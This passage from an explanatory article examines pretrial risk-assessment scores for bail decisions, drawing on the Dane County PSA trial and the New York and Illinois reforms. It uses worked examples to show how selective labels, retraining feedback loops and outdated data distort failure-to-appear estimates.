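| Missed court | 276 (29%) | 282 (30%) |

The score made almost no difference to these totals because the changes it made to some individual decisions cancelled out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it for 43 percent of defendants when not shown the recommendation and 52 percent when shown it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, showing the judge the recommendation lowered the share given cash bail from 15 to 11 percent.

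*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on all 30 months of the trial. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge had the score and 58 percent when the judge did not. But the researchers found no statistically significant change in missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

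### Why the trial left the outcomes hidden

The trial randomised what information the judge received, but the judge still made the release decision. In both groups, some defendants couldn't pay their bail and stayed in jail, so we don't know whether they would have missed court if released. Of the 219 defendants with bail above $1,000, 15 percent missed court, compared with 31 percent of those with signature bonds. High bail probably kept many of the 219 in jail, so their low rate is at least partly an effect of detention.

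Imai and colleagues show how to calculate bounds from such a trial by assuming that cash bail never causes anyone to miss a court date. Their interim counts imply that 30 to 48 percent of all defendants would have missed court if given a signature bond, depending on what those given cash bail would have done. The range would have been narrower if the printout had led the judge to release many more people.

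The trial does reveal whether the score changed the number of mistakes. In each group,

share who would come to court on a signature bond = share who got one and came + share given cash bail needlessly.

Nobody knows how many defendants in either group got needless bail, meaning bail for someone who would have come to court on a signature bond. But case numbers split the defendants at random, so the share who would come to court on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. In the interim counts, 51.6 percent of the defendants without a printout got a signature bond and came to court, compared with 51.1 percent of those with one. Whatever the level of needless bail, it must therefore have been about 0.6 percentage points more common when the judge saw the score. Signature bonds for people who then missed court were about 0.2 points more common. The total difference of 0.8 points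 is far smaller than its margin of error, which is about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this method, likewise found no significant improvement from the score.

The method requires that the printout affect defendants only through the judge's choice of bond, but Imai and colleagues note that the printout could also have influenced other conditions the judge set, such as monitoring.

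Judging the tool on its own is harder, because no group of defendants had bail set automatically by its recommendations. In the group without printouts, the tool recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the judge gave signature bonds, and signature bonds for 89 people whom the judge gave cash bail. The file records whether the 195 came to court, but not whether the 89 would have come on signature bonds. Even if all 89 would have come, the tool would have led to more needless bail than the judge as long as more than 89 of the 195 came. That seems very likely, since about seven in ten people with signature bonds came to court overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues found substantially more needless bail under the tool's recommendations.

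Imai and colleagues report that 29 percent of the 1,891 defendants missed court, whereas Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the later article, give 18 percent for the same number of cases. They describe their data as slightly updated, but a drop that large suggests that the rule for counting a missed date changed.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect, and call both guesses. Bail itself may have done little, since they estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. The PSA may also have sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where failure-to-appear rates differed only modestly between the lowest and highest scores. However, that comparison includes anyone who spent at least one day out of jail. People with high scores got cash bail more often, so many may have spent most of the case in jail, with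 few chances to miss a court date. The PSA could therefore have ranked people better than these rates suggest.

Other researchers have reused the trial data and run into the same gap. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates how different trial designs would have changed judges' decisions, but leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) aims to find a better scoring rule, but the PSA always gives the same recommendation for the same facts, so the trial contains no evidence of how a judge would respond to a different recommendation for those facts.

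The group without scores no longer exists. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) reports in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that, starting 3 January 2020, the county planned to print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

### New York's 2020 law

A law that forces judges to release people they once would have jailed can reveal far more of the missing outcomes than the Dane County trial did. In 2018, New York City judges set money bail for 25 percent of defendants, and 69 percent of those defendants stayed in jail for at least five days. Since January 2020, state law has allowed bail or detention only for certain charges. Judges must release defendants facing other charges, about 73 percent of cases in 2022, but can impose conditions such as supervision. *Quantifying Deterrence Effects in Judge Designs* (Pitman, 2024) uses these cases to study whether supervision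 helps people come to court.

Pitman's sample has 75,262 cases from July 2020 to June 2023. Judges issued a warrant for a missed date in 7.8 percent of them. Kleinberg and colleagues found a failure-to-appear rate of 15.2 percent among defendants whom the city's judges released between 2008 and 2013. We can't conclude from the lower rate that the people judges used to jail were especially reliable, because Pitman's sample omits the more serious charges and one Brooklyn court where judges did not seem to get similar cases. The years also differ, and Pitman's include much of the pandemic.

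The law ended the detention of these defendants, but judges still choose whom to supervise, so a milder version of the selective labels problem remains. Judges assigned supervision to about 14 percent of the defendants they could not detain, and nobody can observe what those people would have done without it. Supervised defendants check in with a social worker one to four times a month and get reminders of their court dates.

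Supervised defendants came to court 11.6 percentage points less often than the others. If 14 percent of the sample had supervision, about 18 percent of supervised defendants and 6 percent of the rest missed court. Without supervision, the overall share missing court would be between 7.8 percent (if supervision changed nobody's behaviour) and about 19 percent (if every supervised defendant would otherwise have missed court). This assumes that supervision never causes a missed date.

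Judges presumably supervise the defendants they consider riskier, which would explain why supervised defendants do worse. Pitman tried to remove this bias by comparing judges who order supervision at different rates. The usual version of that method implied that supervision made people 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to come to court. He finds this implausible and suspects the method fails because judges differ in how well they choose whom to supervise.

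Pitman therefore calculated bounds. He assumed that supervision never makes anyone less likely to appear and that, on average, each judge supervises the people who would benefit most. His preliminary estimate is that supervision raises appearance by 2.9 to 9.9 percent. Because the first assumption rules out harm, the estimate can't be used as evidence that supervision does no harm. If judges also issued warrants to people who skipped a check-in, the data would show missed court dates that never happened. Pitman can't check this directly, but programme staff say that skipping check-ins rarely has consequences for people who come to court.

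### Illinois and before-and-after rates

Illinois ended cash bail in September 2023. In the 22 counties R Street reported on, the rate of warrants for missed court was 13.6 percent before the change and 12.5 percent after. This is evidence against a large rise in recorded absences, but much weaker evidence about how the people judges would previously have jailed behave when released.

Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants a year. Before a reform, it jails 250 and releases 750, of whom 120 miss court. After the reform, it releases all 1,000, and 180 have a missed date on file. If nothing else changed, the 250 newly released people account for the extra 60 absences, a rate of 24 percent, but other changes could produce the same totals.

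| What else changed with the reform | Absences among the 750 | Absences among the 250 | Rate among the 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 60 | 24% |
| New reminders cut the rate among the 750 from 16% to 12% | 90 | 90 | 36% |
| Without money at stake, the rate among the 750 rose to 20% | 150 | 30 | 12% |
| Judges now record only four in five absences | 120 | 105 | 42% |

In the last row, the 180 recorded absences stand for 225 real ones.

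Illinois changed several of these things at about the same time. According to *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025), most counties had no pretrial services before the state created an office to provide them, which began supervising defendants in 2023. The number of people under supervision in rural counties grew by 138 percent between July 2023 and July 2025. Judges can also now jail people for up to 30 days for missing a hearing, which may encourage some to attend.

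The released population changed too, though perhaps less than one would expect from the end of cash bail. Average jail populations fell by 14 percent in urban counties and 25 percent in rural ones over the first year, then partly rebounded. By July 2025, Cook County and a few other large counties held more people before trial than they had under cash bail. Lawyers and officials told the researchers that more people were being jailed for violating release conditions. Those people attend their later hearings from custody, so their files again include appearances that resulted from detention.

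A warrant rate also depends on how judges respond when someone misses court. Terranova and Slepicka (2025), in *Financial pretrial release and innovations in outcome measurement*, separate missed dates that led to a formal response by the court from those that did not, and treat the response as a sign that the person missed court on purpose. If judges in a county became more forgiving, as may have happened in Harris County after 2018, they would issue fewer warrants even if attendance stayed the same.

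Researchers can estimate some of these changes by following a type of defendant whom judges almost always released under both systems. In the example, if that group's failure-to-appear rate fell by a quarter after the reform, the reminders row would look like the best explanation. Researchers would still have to assume that reminders or new recording habits changed everyone else's rate by the same proportion. Neither state's reform shows how people would behave if released on charges for which judges still order detention.

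### How retraining can repeat an error

When a court starts using a score, the score can affect which outcomes the next version learns from. Suppose 100 defendants of type A and 100 of type B come before a court each year. If released, 15 percent of type A and 35 percent of type B would miss court, but the first score predicts 35 percent for type A and 15 percent for type B. The court jails everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 percent. Each year a developer retrains the score on the latest court file, which lists everyone in jail as having appeared.

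| Year | Predicted risk, type A | Predicted risk, type B | Court's decision | Recorded rate, type A | Recorded rate, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 15% | Jails A, releases B | 0% | 35% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% | Releases A, jails B | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 0% | Releases both | 15% | 35% |
| 4 | 15% | 35% | Releases A, jails B | 15% | 0% |

After that, the court jails type B every second year, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Training on several years together would reduce the swings but leave the false appearances in the data.

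If the developer drops the jailed defendants instead, the score for type B becomes correct after one year because the court released those people. Type A has no new outcomes, so the developer has to keep the old estimate of 35 percent or extrapolate from other defendants, and the court may keep jailing people, most of whom would have come to court. Retraining therefore tends to correct scores that are too low but can leave scores that are too high in place. Coding detention as a missed date would be worse, because it would raise the recorded rate for type A to 100 percent.

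Real courts seldom follow a score so strictly. In Dane County, the judge gave signature bonds to 48 percent of the people for whom the tool had recommended cash bail, even after seeing the recommendation, so many of their outcomes are available for retraining. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that the tools have had modest effects on decisions, which also suggests that this loop is weak in most places. It would strengthen if judges trusted the scores more.

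### Past missed dates as an input

The PSA's strongest inputs for predicting missed court dates are past missed dates, and people can usually add to that record only while they are free. Suppose two equally reliable men have each had two earlier cases, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing at least one date in any case he spends free. The first man, who was free during both cases, has a 51 percent chance of having a missed date on his record, while the second, who was in jail throughout both, has almost no chance. If the first man missed a date last year, he gets two points for it, though the second gets one point for a conviction if he pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

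Because older missed court dates count for less, a person who spends two years in jail also benefits from having no recent absences, despite having had little chance to miss court.

This makes the record of past absences less useful for training a model. The group with no past absences includes both people who came to every hearing while free and people who were in jail. Suppose 60 of 100 defendants with a clean record earned it while free, and 10 percent of them will miss court this time. The other 40 were in jail during their earlier cases, and 25 percent of them will miss court. A model that treats them as a single group gives everyone a risk of 16 percent, which is too high for the first 60 people and too low for the other 40.

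Bail reform should also gradually change what the input means. When courts release more people, more people have a chance to miss a court date, so scores in later cases could rise even if people are no less reliable. Kirby's rate per 1,000 days on release would reduce both problems if the court had the jail records, but the court would also have to decide how to score people who have never been free while a case was pending.

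### Retraining when the model decides whose outcomes are visible

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies repeated retraining mathematically. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the behaviour they predict, as when borrowers adjust their finances to satisfy a lender's formula. Earlier researchers proved that if people respond only mildly to a model, repeatedly retraining it on the newest data makes it stable, so that further retraining no longer changes it. Their proof assumes that the developer sees everybody's outcome.

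Valdrighi and colleagues show that the result can fail when a lender sees outcomes only for the people its model accepts. In their example, all applicants would repay, but 90 percent belong to one group and 10 percent to another. The model has a single weight, which can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. It starts by accepting only the smaller group. Retraining on those loans pushes the weight to its maximum, so the model predicts as strongly as it can that the larger group will not repay. If the lender saw everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero. The error can be as large as the range of allowed weights, even though the applicants never change their behaviour. A more flexible model would avoid this error, so the example proves only that such errors are possible.

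Their remedy is to train on real outcomes for accepted people and worst-case outcomes for rejected people. The worst case comes from a range for each person's chance of repaying, which they narrow by assuming that similar people have similar chances. In a bail example, suppose that 20 percent of one type of released defendant miss court, and that the rate for a slightly different type, whom the court always jails, can differ by at most 15 points. Between 5 and 35 percent of the jailed type would then miss court if released. Outcomes from people whom earlier models accepted can narrow the range further.

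A simulation tested this over 400 rounds of lending, with 100,000 observations in each. The average range for rejected applicants shrank to about 8 points. The method came closer than its competitors to the model a lender would have reached with all the outcomes, and retraining on accepted applicants alone ended further away. A doubly robust method went badly wrong, probably because the lender never accepted anybody below the cut-off, which violates positivity.

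If the model rejects everyone below a cut-off, the cap on how fast risk can change between similar people has to come from outside the data. In the main tests, the researchers assumed they knew this cap. A cap that was 50 percent too high gave a worse model, and one that was 50 percent too low gave a better model in this simulation, although the guarantee no longer held. Applying the method to bail would also require the court to identify which appearances happened in custody, because the method treats every recorded outcome as real.

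### Releasing some high-scored defendants at random

In an appendix, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the cap from a small group of applicants whom the lender accepts at random. A court could similarly release a random share of the people it would otherwise jail because of a high score. Judges' private impressions would then not affect who was released, so the outcomes would be representative of that whole group.

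Suppose a court would normally jail 1,000 people a year whose predicted risk of missing court is 35 percent, but releases 100 of them by lottery. If 15 of the 100 miss court, the true rate for the whole group is probably between 8 and 22 percent, and the score is clearly too high. If 35 miss court, the score is about right. The court would then have 35 more missed dates, and 65 people who came to court would have avoided jail. When the developer retrains the score, each person released by lottery counts ten times, to represent all 1,000. Jail staff would also have to confirm that the 100 people were actually released.

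Releasing defendants by lottery faces considerable legal obstacles. Under Wisconsin law, the judge is to consider each defendant's risk and ties to the community, which play no part in a lottery. To detain someone in Illinois, the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee and that no milder condition would be enough. A judge who has accepted that proof would struggle to justify a random release. Some states bar release on certain charges, so a lottery could not include those defendants.

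The lottery benefits the people it releases and leaves those who stay in jail no worse off. The ethical objections are that anyone harmed by a released defendant never agreed to the experiment, and that two defendants with identical files would get different treatment by chance. Limiting the lottery to people whom the court would jail only because they might miss court would reduce the danger to others. But if a court doubts that these people need to be in jail, the presumption of innocence seems a reason to release all of them rather than just one in ten.

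A court could instead randomise the recommendation for defendants near the cut-off and let the judge overrule it. This is closer to what Dane County did, and it keeps the judge responsible for each decision. Judges would overrule some recommendations for reasons not recorded in the file, so the people released would no longer be a random sample. Researchers could still compare everyone in one randomised group with everyone in the other, much as they compare the defendants of lenient and strict judges. They would learn little if judges ignored most of the recommendations.

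### Old data and newer services

Retraining can introduce errors, but so can keeping an old score. In the law review article *Danger Ahead* (2018), Logan Koepke and David Robinson argue that tools trained on data from before a reform will tend to overstate risk afterwards, producing what they call "zombie predictions". If a court starts sending reminders or helping with transport, a person becomes less likely to miss a date, but their score still reflects the earlier conditions. Steging and Zbiegień also list outdated data as one reason automated bail tools can overestimate risk.

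Suppose 30 percent of people with a certain score used to miss court, and new reminders cut that to 20 percent. A judge who relies on the old figure may jail some people who would have come to court if they had received a text message. Once they are in jail, no one can observe that the reminders would have worked for them.

The PSA's developers finished it in 2013. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dane County expanded its text reminders and shortened the time between arrest and first hearing before and during the trial. *Failure to appear in court*, from the Dane County Office of Justice Reform, cites a meta-analysis that found reminders reduce missed dates. If reminders mostly help forgetful people, who are likely to have past absences and therefore high scores, they would also narrow the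 gap in failure-to-appear rates between people with high and low scores. That could be another reason the rates differed so little by score in the county, though nobody has tested it.

Old data can understate risk as well as overstate it. If developers counted jailed people as having appeared, their estimates would be too low. Dane County also used citations instead of arrests more often, which probably kept some low-risk people out of the hearings, raising the average risk of those who remained. People with a PSA failure-to-appear score of 5 missed court almost twice as often in the later New Mexico study as in Kentucky, so a New Mexico court that relied on the older Kentucky figures would have underestimated the risk.

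A court can keep the order of the scores and re-estimate the failure-to-appear rate for each score from recent cases. This works best for low scores, because judges release most people who receive them. For high scores, the court would have to rely on the few people judges trusted enough to release, or on cases from a period when the law required release.
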